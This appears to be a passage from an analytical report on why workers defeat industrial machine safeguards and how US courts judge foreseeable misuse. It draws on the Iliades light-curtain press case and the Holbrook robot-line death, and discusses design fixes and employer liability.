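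The order of the measures matters as well. Pilz's *Stop manipulation*, a safety company's poster on the standard, starts with evaluating why workers would want to defeat a safeguard. The designer then tries to remove that motive through better design or another operating mode, and only afterwards makes the switch harder to defeat. One option is a coded actuator, which the switch can distinguish from others. ISO's highest coding level has more than 1,000 variations, so an ordinary magnet won't work. But workers who still can't clear a jam will look for another way around the safeguard, such as unscrewing the switch.

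*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a trial of a longer version of the matrix at four Canadian companies. Safety practitioners assessed 37 activities on 18 machines against a list of 72 possible incentives. Seven activities were rated "high", including programming a robot by hand and unjamming a conveyor. For safeguards that people were already bypassing, the most common incentive was that bypassing made the work easier, followed by the lack of an operating mode for the job. The researchers suggested hold-to-run controls and a reduced speed, such as a quarter of the original.

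All four companies judged the ratings accurate, but one said the tool was not appropriate for estimating the probability of bypassing. That objection is reasonable, because the tool gives its top two ratings only to safeguards that people have already bypassed. A "high" rating therefore largely reflects past bypassing, which helps a factory decide what to fix first but is less useful to a designer whose machine nobody has used yet. DGUV's matrix suits the designer better because it is based only on the task and the benefit.

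### When the employer can blame the worker

In the United States, OSHA cites the employer for a missing or disabled guard even when a worker disabled it. The employer can answer with the defence of unpreventable employee misconduct. To succeed, it generally has to prove that it:

- had a work rule designed to prevent the violation;
- communicated the rule adequately to its workers;
- took steps to discover violations;
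- enforced the rule effectively when it found any.

A signed training sheet helps with only the first two points. For example, a technician might reach past a taped-over gate switch every morning while the shift supervisor walks by. After an accident, the company produces the rule and the technician's signature. But the supervisor's knowledge normally counts as the company's, and the company did nothing, so the workers had good reason to think that the written rule did not apply in practice. The defence would have a much better chance if the company had checked its gate switches regularly, at unannounced times, and had records of warnings and suspensions. If the supervisor taped the switch, that is itself strong evidence of lax enforcement.

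By this standard, an American employer would probably lose a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated, and half of DGUV's respondents knew of such cases. The car-parts plant where a robot killed a worker in 1986 would also have had trouble defending itself. It had a rule and repeated it after the robot first struck him, but one reminder is weak evidence of enforcement.

The defence applies to the government's citation. Workers' compensation generally doesn't depend on fault, and claims against the machine's manufacturer follow other rules. German authorities can also penalise people other than the worker. In one case that DGUV describes, people from maintenance and production management received fines.

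The weakness of the defence is that it depends mostly on how well the company enforced its rule and little on why people broke it. A company can have a good file of warnings while the machine still takes ten minutes to shut down. The matrix would reveal this problem, and an employer who uses it and finds a "high" incentive can hardly argue later that the misconduct was a surprise.

### Does this reward rule-breakers?

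The handheld mode gives every worker a quick way to clear a jam, so cheating no longer has an advantage. In the old cell, a worker who taped over a switch could clear the jam in one minute, while a worker who followed the rule needed ten, so cheating was rewarded every day. A manager might object that the redesign gives the cheaters what they wanted, and it does, but they were already using the quick method in the old cell.

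The objection is right about some other changes. A factory that removes a gate because people keep defeating it has given in to them. Changes to a safeguard should remove only unnecessary obstruction. DGUV's guidance for buyers and designers is that safeguards have to protect the operator without obstructing the work more than is absolutely necessary.

Workers may also enter more often if entry is easier. If they enter twice as often but each entry carries a tenth of the risk, the total risk still falls by 80%. If the slow mode only halves the risk of each entry, doubling the number of entries leaves the total risk unchanged. The designer has to make the slow mode safe enough for how often workers will use it.

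Discipline can still help. Asked what prevents people from defeating safeguards, 72.4% of respondents to DGUV's second survey chose intelligent safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, 66.9% chose a clear commitment from management, and 48.8% chose tougher action after incidents. The matrix helps to decide when such action is fair. If someone defeats a safeguard when the incentive is "low", DGUV concludes that poor machine design is not the cause. Punishment is unfair if the incentive is "high", because the worker was trying to do the job the company gave them.

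## A press operator who leaned past a light curtain

On 10 June 2011 a 500-ton press closed on Steven Iliades, an operator who had leaned into it to pick up rubber parts. He sued the manufacturer, Dieffenbacher, and the Michigan courts had to decide whether his misuse was reasonably foreseeable, a question ISO asks designers to settle in advance. Iliades had broken his employer's rules and relied on a light curtain that couldn't detect him where he was.

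### How the press restarted with a person inside

The press moulded rubber parts for cars at a company called Flexible Products. It closed two large plates around a mould, injected rubber, and opened so the operator could take the part out. Each cycle took less than ten minutes. In manual mode, the press moved only when the operator pressed a button or pushed a joystick. In automatic mode, it paused for the operator to remove the part and then started the next cycle by itself.

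A light curtain crossed the front opening, and the press stopped when an arm broke a beam. Once the arm was out again, some presses at the plant stayed stopped until someone pressed a restart button. Press Number 25, which injured Iliades, had no such button and resumed its cycle as soon as the beams were clear. It could therefore restart with someone in danger, because a person who had got completely past the beams no longer blocked them.

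According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Steven Iliades v Dieffenbacher North America Inc* (2016), an operator familiar with the press said there was a gap between the light curtain and the press opening where a thin person could stand.

Iliades normally worked on another press, which was out of order that day. According to Justice Zahra (2018) in *Iliades v Dieffenbacher North America Inc*, he came back from a break and, without switching to manual mode, reached for parts that had fallen to the floor of the press. He used a "parts grabber", a pole with a gripper at the end. His back and torso were inside the press and his right knee was on its metal skirting, while his left foot was still on the floor. The light curtain's beams cleared and the press closed on him. He banged a tool against the side until the foreman noticed, and partly dismantling the press to free him took about 15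 minutes. He had serious back fractures and severe burns, and still suffers from chronic pain, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Why the press had a curtain instead of a door

Flexible Products bought the press in 1994 with a physical safety door. Dieffenbacher later replaced such doors with light curtains because customers keen to keep production going were bypassing the doors, which the manufacturer found "scary". This is consistent with DGUV's view that people are less tempted to defeat a safeguard that gets in their way less. But a closed door keeps people out, while a light curtain lets them in and detects them only while they are crossing it.

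The curtain didn't remove the time pressure either. The operators had production targets to meet. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Steven Iliades v Dieffenbacher North America Inc* (2018), noted that operators commonly reached in before the press had fully stopped because this saved 10 to 20 seconds per part. At one part every ten minutes, that adds up to 8 to 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

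The approved alternatives were awkward. Trainers told operators not to rely on the curtain, but also not to switch a press off except in a true emergency. They conceded that stopping the press with the curtain was sometimes the only practical option. Opening the side or back doors shut down the motor and the pump, and one of Dieffenbacher's engineers testified that turning the pump off every five minutes would be "stupid".

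Joe Whiteside, who trained Iliades, testified that he had told him always to select manual mode before going inside the press. He also said that nobody needed to reach in during automatic running, because clean-up came at the end of the shift. So Iliades had a permitted way to do the job and chose a shortcut. In DGUV's matrix, the incentive to defeat the safeguard would therefore be "present" instead of "high".

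### Michigan's test for misuse

The Michigan Legislature's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961* protects a manufacturer from liability for harm caused by misuse "unless the misuse was reasonably foreseeable". Under the act, the judge, not the jury, decides whether there was misuse and whether it was foreseeable.

The act defines misuse as use "in a materially different manner than the product's intended use". This includes:

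- use that is inconsistent with the product's specifications and standards;
- use contrary to a warning or instruction from the manufacturer, the seller or another person with relevant knowledge or training;
- use for which a reasonably prudent person would not consider the product suitable.

The second item makes misuse easy to establish, because the instruction can come from the employer's trainer. So most of the argument is about foreseeability, which the act does not define.

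In 2014 the trial judge ruled for Dieffenbacher without a trial. The Court of Appeals reversed 2–1 in 2016, using a standard from criminal law that treats ordinary carelessness as foreseeable and gross negligence as unforeseeable. The state's Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard in 2018. Zahra wrote for the court that foreseeability depends on whether the manufacturer knew or should have known of the particular misuse when it made the product, not on how reckless the user was. A manufacturer might be expected to know of a misuse because it is common practice or because the product itself makes it foreseeable.

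This test is narrower than ISO's in two ways. ISO asks designers to consider whole categories of predictable behaviour, such as taking the line of least resistance, whereas Michigan's test concerns one specific act. Michigan also disregards what a manufacturer learns after making the machine. That could matter here because Dieffenbacher made the press by 1994 but the curtain dates from 1997. Dieffenbacher's experience with bypassed doors may have come too late to count if 1994 is the right date, but it came in time if the curtain counts as a new design decision. None of the opinions addresses which date applies.

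### The majority's reasoning

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Michigan Court of Appeals, where the same three judges split the same way in October 2018. The two-judge majority first found that Iliades had misused the press. They did so reluctantly, because they thought the statute might be absurd in treating any departure from instructions as misuse.

The judges then reasoned that some departure from safety instructions is inevitable, and that departures that keep production running are foreseeable too, as Dieffenbacher knew from the doors. Operators will also come to rely on a safety device that seems reliable, whatever their training. However, the judges left open whether Dieffenbacher knew, or should have anticipated, that parts would fall where an operator couldn't efficiently retrieve them without partly entering the press. They thought that judges with little experience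 of machine design couldn't answer this from the record, so the case had to continue.

The first stage of the argument is too broad, because if misuse is foreseeable simply because people break rules, then every misuse is foreseeable and the statute protects nobody. The later stages are stronger because they concern this machine. The company had issued parts grabbers, which suggests that fallen parts were common, and the front opening was the only convenient way in.

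Judge Jansen (2016) had made the main objection in an earlier dissent in *Steven Iliades and Jane Iliades v Dieffenbacher North America Inc*. Jansen accepted that an operator might foreseeably put a hand into the press, which is why the curtain was there, but considered partly climbing inside to be different conduct. There was no evidence that operators routinely did it, and no record of such an injury in the more than 13 years since the curtain was installed.

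The lack of injuries is weak evidence. The majority replied that it shows at most that the safety features usually worked, and testimony from James Preston, a production supervisor who had operated the press, supports that reading. He said the press had started its cycle while he was behind the curtain. He was unhurt, thought it had happened because he was "so skinny", and told no supervisor. Accident records miss harmless entries like this one. Iliades also testified that he had leaned further into presses before.

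Jansen's distinction between reaching and climbing is better, but it affects what the machine does more than what the worker expects. Someone who puts an arm through the curtain and someone who leans in up to the hips both expect the beams to protect them. An arm keeps the beams broken, so the press stays still, but someone who leans in further may clear the beams, and then the press restarts. The worker loses the protection when the danger is greatest, and an operator who has used the curtain safely for a year has little reason to suspect this.

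### The 2019 dissent

Dieffenbacher appealed again, but the Michigan Supreme Court declined to take the case (*Steven Iliades v. Dieffenbacher North America Inc*, 2019). Zahra dissented, joined by Justice Markman. He argued that a manufacturer might foresee a worker ignoring one safety feature but not all of them. According to Zahra, Iliades had left the press in automatic mode, climbed partly inside and failed to use the parts grabber properly.

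This argument would work if the three failures were independent. Suppose workers break each of three rules one time in ten. If the breaches are unrelated, workers will break all three one time in a thousand. If they break them all for the same reason, such as being in a hurry, they could break all three nearly one time in ten. A worker who wants a fallen part back quickly has the same motive to skip manual mode as to lean in.

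Iliades probably didn't ignore every safeguard either. He testified that he had the tool in his hand, and Zahra's own 2018 opinion describes him as using it. He was also counting on the light curtain to hold the press still. The safeguards he disregarded were mostly instructions, which ISO ranks below guards because they depend on the user.

Zahra's second argument was that manufacturers have less reason to add several layers of protection if a court will still hold them liable when a worker goes past them all. This argument has some merit, because a company that will pay the same damages with four safeguards as with one gains no legal benefit from the other three.

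But the ruling only removed a defence at an early stage. To hold Dieffenbacher liable, Iliades would still have had to prove that the press was defective, and good safeguards would count in the manufacturer's favour on that question. Extra layers also prevent injuries, and therefore lawsuits. Zahra's own rule would create a worse incentive. Each instruction a manufacturer adds is one more that an injured worker can be shown to have ignored, so the company could cheaply strengthen its defence by printing a longer manual without changing the machine.

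The 2019 order left the appeal ruling in place. None of these decisions settled whether the press was defective.

### States where misuse only reduces damages

Michigan's statute bars the whole claim if the misuse was unforeseeable, which is a common rule. In *Product Liability and Safety*, a guide to US law, Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026) still say that unforeseeable misuse bars recovery if it causes the injury. Other states treat misuse as comparative fault and divide responsibility by percentage.

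The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, supports this second approach. The Institute is a private body, and courts can adopt or reject its work. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, published by In Compliance, explains that under the Restatement, misuse is relevant to whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how much the user's fault should reduce the damages.

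Arizona changed from one approach to the other in *Jimenez v. Sears, Roebuck and Co.*, a case about a power tool. Chief Justice Feldman (1995) wrote that Richard Jimenez had been using a disc grinder for about 45 minutes when the disc shattered and injured him. The seller said Jimenez had turned the guard away from himself and hadn't worn the apron that the manual recommended. A leather apron would have cost more than the grinder. The trial judge told the jury to find for the seller only if misuse was the sole cause of the injury, and otherwise to award full damages. The jury awarded Jimenez $112,000.

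The Arizona Supreme Court held that the jury should have been able to assign Jimenez a percentage of the fault. If the jury had assigned him 30%, he would have received $78,400. This reduction applies when a defect and misuse both contributed to the injury. Misuse still defeats the claim in Arizona when it is the only cause.

Suppose a jury found someone like Iliades 40% responsible for $1 million in losses. In a state that reduces damages by the plaintiff's share of responsibility, he would get $600,000 if he proved a defect, but in Michigan he would get nothing if the judge found his misuse unforeseeable, however bad the design was.

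An all-or-nothing rule is hard to defend when courts disagree so much about what is foreseeable. *In Compliance* lists cases in which a young person rocked a drinks machine until it fell, and courts reached opposite answers. Dividing fault by percentage makes the result depend less on a single yes-or-no judgement. The all-or-nothing rule does have an advantage for manufacturers, since a judge can dismiss a far-fetched claim before the cost of a trial. Juries can also be unpredictable with percentages, as in the later case of a driver who looked away from the road with Tesla's Autopilot on.

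Dividing fault by percentage creates a problem for safeguards. Van Flein (2002) points out in *Allocation of Fault and Products Liability* that machine guards, seat belts and gun safeties exist because people make mistakes. If each mistake reduces the manufacturer's share, a company that sells a defective safety device could escape most of its liability by blaming the mistakes the device was meant to handle. Van Flein's example is an Alaskan seat belt case in which the state's Supreme Court wanted the jury to allocate fault to the driver who had caused the crash. By contrast, Florida's Supreme Court had held that fault for a crash should not ordinarily reduce a claim for the extra injuries caused by a defective car. The state's legislature overturned that rule in 2011.

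Applied to the press, Van Flein's argument would give little weight to Iliades putting his body through the opening, because the curtain was there to guard against that. It is fairer to blame him for leaving the press in automatic mode. A jury could reduce his damages for that without blaming him for the curtain's blind spot.

### Foreseeable misuse is not proof of a defect

A later Michigan case shows how much an injured person still has to prove. In August 2019, Edward Syron got out of his Ford Escape and left the engine running to keep the air conditioning on for his wife and daughter. The car was still in Drive, and it rolled into a pond, where both passengers drowned. The family first blamed a known gear-shifting fault, but the car's data showed that the last recorded shift was into Drive, less than a minute before the driver's door opened.

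The family then argued that Ford should have fitted a system that shifts the car into Park when the driver gets out. The trial judge refused to dismiss the claim on the grounds of misuse, because Ford's warning chime was evidence that Ford knew drivers sometimes got out without shifting into Park. But the judge dismissed the claim on other grounds, and the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld the decision in *Estate of Mary T Syron v. Ford Motor Company* (2025).

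The appeal judges explained that misuse is a defence. The defence fails if the misuse was foreseeable, but the injured person must still prove a design defect. In Michigan, that means proving that the product was not reasonably safe when it left the manufacturer and that a practical, technically feasible alternative was available. The alternative must have been able to prevent the harm without making the product significantly less useful or creating an equal or greater risk to others.

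The Syron family lost for several reasons. The car met federal safety standards, so Michigan law presumed the manufacturer wasn't liable, and the family didn't rebut that presumption. Automatic systems like those the family proposed were uncommon in comparable cars of the time, and the family had no figures on how often drivers mistakenly left a car in Drive. Their failure-to-warn claim also failed, because the danger of that mistake is obvious.

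The court was right to separate the two questions. Ford could foresee that drivers would forget to select Park, but it could also foresee that they would speed, and no car can prevent every predictable error. The demand for figures is harsher, because nobody may be counting the mistakes that cause no harm, as the accident records for robots show, and a manufacturer is better placed to start counting them than a bereaved family.

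*Tenth Circuit Provides Stark Application of Open and Obvious Danger Defense* (McGuireWoods, 2026) describes a tractor case in which a federal appeals court took a similar view of obvious dangers. A farmer, relying on an automatic shut-off, jumped down from his moving tractor to remove something in its path, and the tractor ran him over. The court overturned the jury's verdict for him, but left open the possibility that automation could change a machine so much that a once obvious danger is no longer obvious.

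Iliades had a better argument than either of them. The trial judge found that he knew the press would restart when the beams cleared. But there was no evidence that he knew leaning further in would clear them, since he had never worked on this press before that day. He could also cite the restart buttons on other presses in the same factory as a simple alternative. He would still have had to show that such a button was practical when Dieffenbacher supplied the press.

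### Designing the restart

A light curtain can reliably signal a machine to stop, but once its beams are clear again, they show only that nobody is crossing them. The controls on Press Number 25 used this signal both to stop the press and to let it run again, although it was good enough only for stopping.

According to EHS Today's *Machine Safeguarding*, engineers realized soon after light curtains appeared that the beams could also start a machine. The operator reaches through to load a part, and the machine starts when the hands come out. This works if the opening is too small for anyone to get past the beams without still breaking them, but it is dangerous if a person can fit completely behind them.

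US workplace rules reflect the difference, although unevenly. OSHA (1992) allows a presence sensor to start a stroke on a mechanical power press only under special requirements. OSHA (1985) did not prohibit the practice on hydraulic presses but said the protection must be fully effective throughout the cycle. In a letter about another press, OSHA (1998) concluded that a light curtain would not be effective where employees might inadvertently walk into the press bed while the machine was operational. On mills and calenders, which squeeze material between rollers, OSHA (2013) requires trip switches that must be reset by hand.

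The simplest change to Press Number 25 would have been a restart button outside the curtain. Iliades testified that he hadn't pressed anything to restart the press, so it would probably have stayed open if restarting it had required pressing that button. The driverless forklift in Washington State had the same fault, restarting by itself once its sensors no longer detected an obstruction.

The button should be where the person pushing it can see the whole inside of the press and where nobody inside can reach it. The controls should also require a new push each time, so that taping the button down doesn't work. Pushing a button beside the opening takes a second or two, so workers have much less reason to cheat than they would with a door that shuts off the pump.

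A button alone still relies on whoever presses it to look first, and a colleague might not. The designer could also deal with the gap by adding a second, horizontal row of beams to cover the space behind the first, or a fixed bar to make that space too narrow to stand in. Moving the curtain right up to the press may not be possible, because the press needs time to stop before a hand reaches it. Dieffenbacher could have found the gap with a tape measure, without predicting how operators behave.

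## A technician who climbed a wall between robot zones

On 7 July 2015 a robot at a car-parts plant in Ionia, Michigan, crushed the head of Wanda Holbrook, a 57-year-old maintenance technician. She had climbed over a lowered wall to free another robot that had stalled. Her husband sued the companies behind the assembly line, and in 2021 a federal judge applied the foreseeability test from the Iliades case. In Iliades, the Michigan appeal judges couldn't tell from the record whether the press manufacturer should have anticipated the misuse. In the Holbrook case, an engineer from the company that built the line had testified about what the wall was for.

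### Six zones and how to enter them

The line made trailer hitches for Ford's F-150 pickup trucks. Ford had ordered the hitches from Flex-N-Gate, whose affiliate Ventra Ionia ran the plant and employed Holbrook. Flex-N-Gate bought the robots from their manufacturer, FANUC, and hired a Canadian integrator, Prodomax, to turn them into automated assembly lines.

According to the judge, Jarbou (2021), in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, the line had six enclosed zones with movable walls between them. The walls slid up to close off a zone and partly down to let robots pass parts across. Three neighbouring zones matter here:

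| | Zone 130 | Wall | Zone 140 | Wall | Zone 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal production | Robot places hitches in zone 140 | Partly lowered | Robots weld the hitches in two fixtures | Partly lowered | Robot takes the welded hitches away to cool |
| If Holbrook had entered zone 140 by its door | Running, but shut out of zone 140 | Raised | Stopped | Held down by the stalled robot | Stopped, except under hand control |
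| What happened | Running | Partly lowered | Running | Held down by the stalled robot | Stopped, except under hand control |

Each zone had at least one door. To enter, a technician pressed a "request to enter" button outside the door and waited for a light to turn from red to green. The button stopped the robots in that zone and raised its walls, so robots in neighboring zones could keep working without reaching in. The technician then opened the door and followed the lockout/tagout procedure by hanging a tagged lock on it so that nobody could close it. The robots inside would not resume automatic operation while the door was open.

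### How the accident happened

Jarbou's account has six steps:

1. The zone 150 robot reached over the lowered wall to pick up a welded hitch. The hitch was crooked in its fixture, so the robot couldn't pull it out and stalled, stretched across the wall.
2. Holbrook powered down zone 150 and went in. The wall between zones 140 and 150 should have risen, but the stalled robot was lying on it.
3. To free the robot, she had to guide it from inside zone 140 with its teach pendant. The rules required her to leave zone 150, walk to the zone 140 door and press the button there. She climbed over the wall instead.
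4. Because she hadn't pressed that button, zone 140 still had power and the wall on the far side, next to zone 130, stayed down.
5. She moved the stalled robot out of the way. The sensors in zone 140 then wrongly signalled that a fixture was empty.
6. A robot from zone 130 brought in a new hitch and pinned her head against the one already in the fixture. The zone 140 robots tried to weld the new hitch and burned her face.

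A preliminary entry from MIOSHA, Michigan's workplace safety regulator, records that a robot arm pinned the technician's head between a hitch plate and a metal fixture, which nobody disputes. The climb is a strong inference. Michigan State University's *Case 404*, a summary of the same death, reports that the zone 140 door was closed with its interlock in place, so she must have come in another way. According to Jarbou, both sides considered the stalled robot and the climb the most likely course of events, but nobody knows why she climbed. The sensor error is less certain, and Jarbou says only that it "appears" to have happened.

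The sensor explanation is plausible because the sensors were so sensitive that they could signal the fixture was free if a hitch rocked or shifted by four millimetres. Pulling a stuck gripper off a crooked hitch could easily move the hitch that far.

Michigan State University gives a different account of the last moments, in which the zone 150 robot was still inside zone 140 when the other robot came in. The programming was supposed to keep the two from being there at the same time. If that account is right, a false sensor signal can't be the whole explanation, because a second check also failed or didn't apply to a robot under hand control. Jarbou's opinion doesn't mention such a check.

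Some newspapers simplified the story. IBTimes UK's *'Rogue robot' blamed for crushing human colleague to death at Michigan factory* took its framing from the husband's lawsuit. The complaint, as quoted by Courthouse News, was more precise and argued that the zone 130 robot should never have entered zone 140 or tried to load a fixture that already held a hitch. That fairly describes a control failure, but the robot was probably following its program with wrong information about the hitch and none about Holbrook.

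The part sensors had a weakness like that of the light curtain on Press Number 25. They could help the controls decide where to put the next hitch by detecting an empty fixture, but they couldn't detect a person standing beside it. Their errors were also dangerous, because a disturbed hitch registered as missing and brought in another robot. The controls could have checked the signal against the robots' movements. If no robot had carried the hitch away, the controls should have treated the fixture as full until a technician confirmed that it was empty.

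### Why the shortcut was tempting

A raised platform stood in front of the wall in zone 150, and the lowered wall rose only 37 inches (94 cm) above it. Holbrook could see the jam on the other side. To reach it by the approved route, she had to leave through one door, walk round to another, and repeat the request and lock steps. Under DGUV's incentive matrix, the time saved by climbing would be enough to rate the incentive to climb as at least "present".

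The pendant may have made the approved route even harder. It was cabled to the zone 150 robot, but she needed it in zone 140. Jarbou doesn't discuss whether the cable would have reached through both doors. If it wouldn't have, the designer should have moved the pendant's socket or provided a second one.

On an ordinary day, a technician who entered zone 150 would have found a raised safety wall between her and zone 140. This fault held the wall down and also gave her a reason to cross. The designers could have found the problem by going through each likely fault and checking where the walls would be.

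### The integrator had foreseen the climb

Prodomax asked Jarbou to dismiss the product liability claims on the grounds of unforeseeable misuse. Holbrook's husband accepted that climbing the wall was misuse, so the two sides disputed only whether it was foreseeable.

Jarbou ruled that Prodomax could foresee the climb because it had foreseen it. Bill Richardson, the company's engineering manager, had testified that the walls, even when lowered, were meant to keep people from crossing between zones. Jarbou also cited the platform and the 37 inches.

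Prodomax argued that it had intended workers to follow the safety procedures. Jarbou replied that most manufacturers intend this, and that a manufacturer can intend safe use and still foresee unsafe use. Prodomax also said it had received no reports of people climbing the walls. Jarbou considered reports unnecessary because the company had already taken measures against climbing. The lack of reports was weak evidence anyway, since people rarely report harmless shortcuts.

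Prodomax then argued that nobody could have expected Holbrook to do something so dangerous, and that her conduct was unreasonable. Jarbou answered that the walls showed Prodomax had expected it, and that the test is whether the misuse was foreseeable, even if it was unreasonable. The danger was also less obvious to Holbrook than to a judge reading the file, because she had switched off the zone she came from, and the robot that killed her came from the far side of zone 140.

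The wall became the best evidence that Prodomax had foreseen climbing, so a manufacturer could object that this reasoning penalizes it for building safeguards. A company that left the gap open could claim that it never expected anyone to cross there. That claim would probably fail, because Michigan's test also covers misuse that the manufacturer should have known about, and a low opening between two robot zones is an obvious place to cross. The company would also have more trouble defending the design itself.

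The ruling removed one defence but did not decide whether the line was defective. Jarbou allowed that it might have been "as safe as could be reasonably expected". *Holbrook* matters to designers because a barrier against some behaviour makes it hard to argue later that the behaviour was unforeseeable, so they should ask at the design stage what happens when someone gets past the barrier.

### Dangers that cannot be designed out

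Finally, Prodomax argued that it was "utterly impossible" to guard absolutely against a user determined to evade the safety devices. Jarbou conceded that this might be true but said it belonged to a different defence, which the company had not raised in its motion. Under Michigan's statute, a manufacturer is not liable for harm from an inherent characteristic of a product that it can't eliminate "without substantially compromising the product's usefulness or desirability".

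Jarbou's example was a chainsaw. Anyone can foresee that people will misuse one, but a chainsaw that couldn't cut a person might not cut wood either. A manufacturer can therefore lose the misuse defence because the misuse was foreseeable, but still win the case because nobody could remove the danger without making the product useless.

The defence looks harder to apply to this line. The line is useful partly because its robots are fast and strong, and some danger to a person among them is unavoidable. But letting a robot enter a zone where a technician is working adds nothing to production. Prodomax would have had to show that preventing such entry would make the line substantially less useful, and the change that followed Holbrook's death made that difficult to show.

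### Stopping one zone or stopping them all

Within hours of the accident, someone reprogrammed the line so that opening any door stopped all the zones involved. Jarbou explains in a footnote that the new program treated several zones as one large zone with many entrances. The large zone included zones 130, 140 and 150, but may not have included all six. Holbrook's husband argued that Prodomax should have programmed the line this way from the start.

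The new program would very probably have saved her. When she opened the zone 150 door, the zone 130 robot would also have stopped, and it would have stayed stopped however she got into zone 140. She could still have broken the rule, but the robots would have posed little risk to her as she climbed. The approved procedure would also have been quicker, because one lock on one door would have protected her in all three zones.

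The change was made quickly, which shows that it was technically easy, but Jarbou gives no figures for how much it reduced production. Suppose technicians enter these zones ten times in an eight-hour shift, for five minutes each time. If the old program would have kept half of the production going during those visits, the new one loses the equivalent of 25 minutes of output, about 5% of the shift.

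The lost production time would probably be lower, because the zones worked in sequence. When zone 140 stopped, the zone 130 robot had nowhere to put its hitches. If the neighbouring robots ran out of work after a minute, joining the zones would lose at most ten minutes a shift, or about 2%, plus the time needed to restart more robots after each visit. Zone-by-zone shutdown is easier to justify on lines with storage between the zones, where one part of the line can work for an hour while another is stopped.

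A larger shutdown can also give people a new reason to break the rules. If opening any door stops most of the line, supervisors may discourage technicians from opening doors, and technicians may look for a way in that doesn't trigger the stop. The factory would need to check for this after the change.

The designers could also have chosen a more limited fix, in which the controls treated a wall that failed to rise as an open door to the next zone. The stalled robot would then have caused zone 140 to stop and its other wall to rise. Production would have lost time only during this kind of fault, but other ways of climbing between zones would have remained dangerous.

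Stopping more zones doesn't help a worker inside if somebody closes the door and restarts the machine. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old who was cleaning a sensor inside a robot enclosure on 2 December 2024. The entrance sensors had stopped the robot, but a co-worker who didn't know he was there reset it from the control panel. Michigan State University's *Case 318* describes a similar death, in which a robot pinned a 38-year-old welding technician against a storage rack. He had not put his lock on the gate, and his colleagues found the gate closed and the robot in automatic mode.

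Lockout/tagout prevents this, but only if people use it, and neither Holbrook nor the welding technician did. As in the 1984 accident, a sensor that detects people inside the zone would have been a useful backup.

### Why the control program was part of the product

The old shutdown rule was a few lines in a programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that controlled when the robots moved and what they did when a door opened. Holbrook's husband wanted to sue over this programming for ordinary negligence. Michigan's product liability statute replaces such claims when a product caused the harm, and it caps damages unless the defendant was grossly negligent. He therefore argued that the program was not a product, which the companies disputed.

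No Michigan court had decided the question, so Jarbou had to predict how the state's courts would rule. Under the statute, a product includes "any and all component parts". Jarbou reasoned that the assembly line was a product because a Michigan court had already treated a prefabricated house as one. Jarbou also reasoned that the program was an essential part of the line, since the husband's own lawyers had pointed out that the robots wouldn't have moved without it.

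Jarbou's second reason didn't require the program to be a product. The statute covers a product's design as well as its manufacture. The program determined how the line worked and how much of it kept running during maintenance, so a complaint about the program concerned the line's design.

Holbrook's husband raised four main objections:

- Prodomax had programmed the line only after installing it in the plant. Jarbou replied that the program was part of the design wherever the company had written it.
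- The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) defines products mainly as tangible property. Jarbou found no court applying Michigan law that had used this definition, and thought the state's wording was broader.
- The 2019 edition of a standard law dictionary also limits products to tangible things. The legislature wrote its definition in 1995, so Jarbou used the 1990 edition, which includes things produced by "intellectual effort".
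- Commercial law sometimes treats software as a service. Jarbou answered that Michigan's definition of production was so broad that it covered most of Prodomax's work on the line anyway.

The second line of reasoning is more persuasive than the argument from dictionaries. If a mechanical switch had controlled which robots stopped when a door opened, nobody would doubt that it was part of the line's design. Using software to control this has the same effect on a person inside.

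Each side argued the opposite of its usual position. Alexander and Stegmaier, lawyers who defend companies, explained that software firms normally don't want their work to count as a product, because product liability can be stricter than negligence. They believed *Holbrook* was the first decision to treat software as a product under a state's product liability law, and they warned that how easily software can be changed could count against its makers in court. An integrator that can correct a dangerous shutdown rule in an afternoon will struggle to argue that a safer rule was impractical.

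They also conclude that under product liability "products must always perform safely". That overstates the ruling, since Jarbou accepted that a dangerous product might be as safe as anyone could reasonably expect. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Software Liability* (2022) noted that courts had mostly found that software is not a product, and called *Holbrook* a possible outlier. The decision depends heavily on Michigan's broad wording and concerns a program that controlled one physical machine, so it is weaker support for treating an app or a stand-alone program as a product.

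### Why the purchaser left the case

The ruling on software also ended the case against Flex-N-Gate, which had bought the line. Because the program was part of a product, the husband could not sue over it for negligence. He was left with product liability claims, which Michigan allows against manufacturers and sellers. Both sides agreed that Flex-N-Gate was neither, so Jarbou dismissed the claims against it.

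This result is logical but awkward. A purchaser that neither makes nor sells a line can still influence how it shuts down, for example by demanding that the rest of the line keep running during repairs. A claim over that decision can then fail under both headings. The opinion doesn't identify who chose zone-by-zone shutdown, so it is unclear whether Flex-N-Gate had any such influence here.

The robot makers were already out of the lawsuit. According to Law360's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*, a judge released one of them in August 2019 because none of its machines were involved. The parties agreed to drop FANUC in June 2021. FANUC had supplied the line's robots, but the dispute was about how the integrator had connected them.

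### The employer's fine and the bar on suing it

After the accident, the state regulator issued the employer one serious citation because workers had not used lockout. Michigan State University quotes the citation as covering entry for "minor adjustments", including the placement or pick-up of parts. This suggests that Holbrook was clearing a familiar fault.

CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot* reported a proposed fine of $7,000 and the inspectors' view that a lockout device could have halted the machine. The World Socialist Web Site (2017), an outlet very critical of the company, reported that federal records showed the fine was dismissed after an appeal. FastDOL's *Ventra Ionia LLC*, a copy of the federal data, supports this. It lists no violations and no penalty for the inspection that began on the day of her death. Neither source explains why the fine was dismissed,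 so whether the company used the employee misconduct defence is unknown.

Even if the employer had paid in full, the $7,000 fine would have been about 0.2% of the roughly $3.48 million that Prodomax's assembly lines cost. A fine that small gives a company little financial reason to accept slower production.

Holbrook's husband sued the companies that he said had made and installed the equipment, not her employer, as FindLaw noted. Under workers' compensation, injured employees or their families receive benefits without having to prove fault. In return, they generally can't sue the employer for negligence, a restriction lawyers call the exclusive remedy rule.

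Another Michigan claim shows that the rule can decide a case. LexisNexis' *Complaint underlying Michigan state jury award of over 5 million to man* (2017) describes a man who was severely burned in his sister's food truck. The defendants argued that workers' compensation barred his negligence claim because he had been working for them. The judge found that he was not their employee, and a jury awarded him over $5 million.

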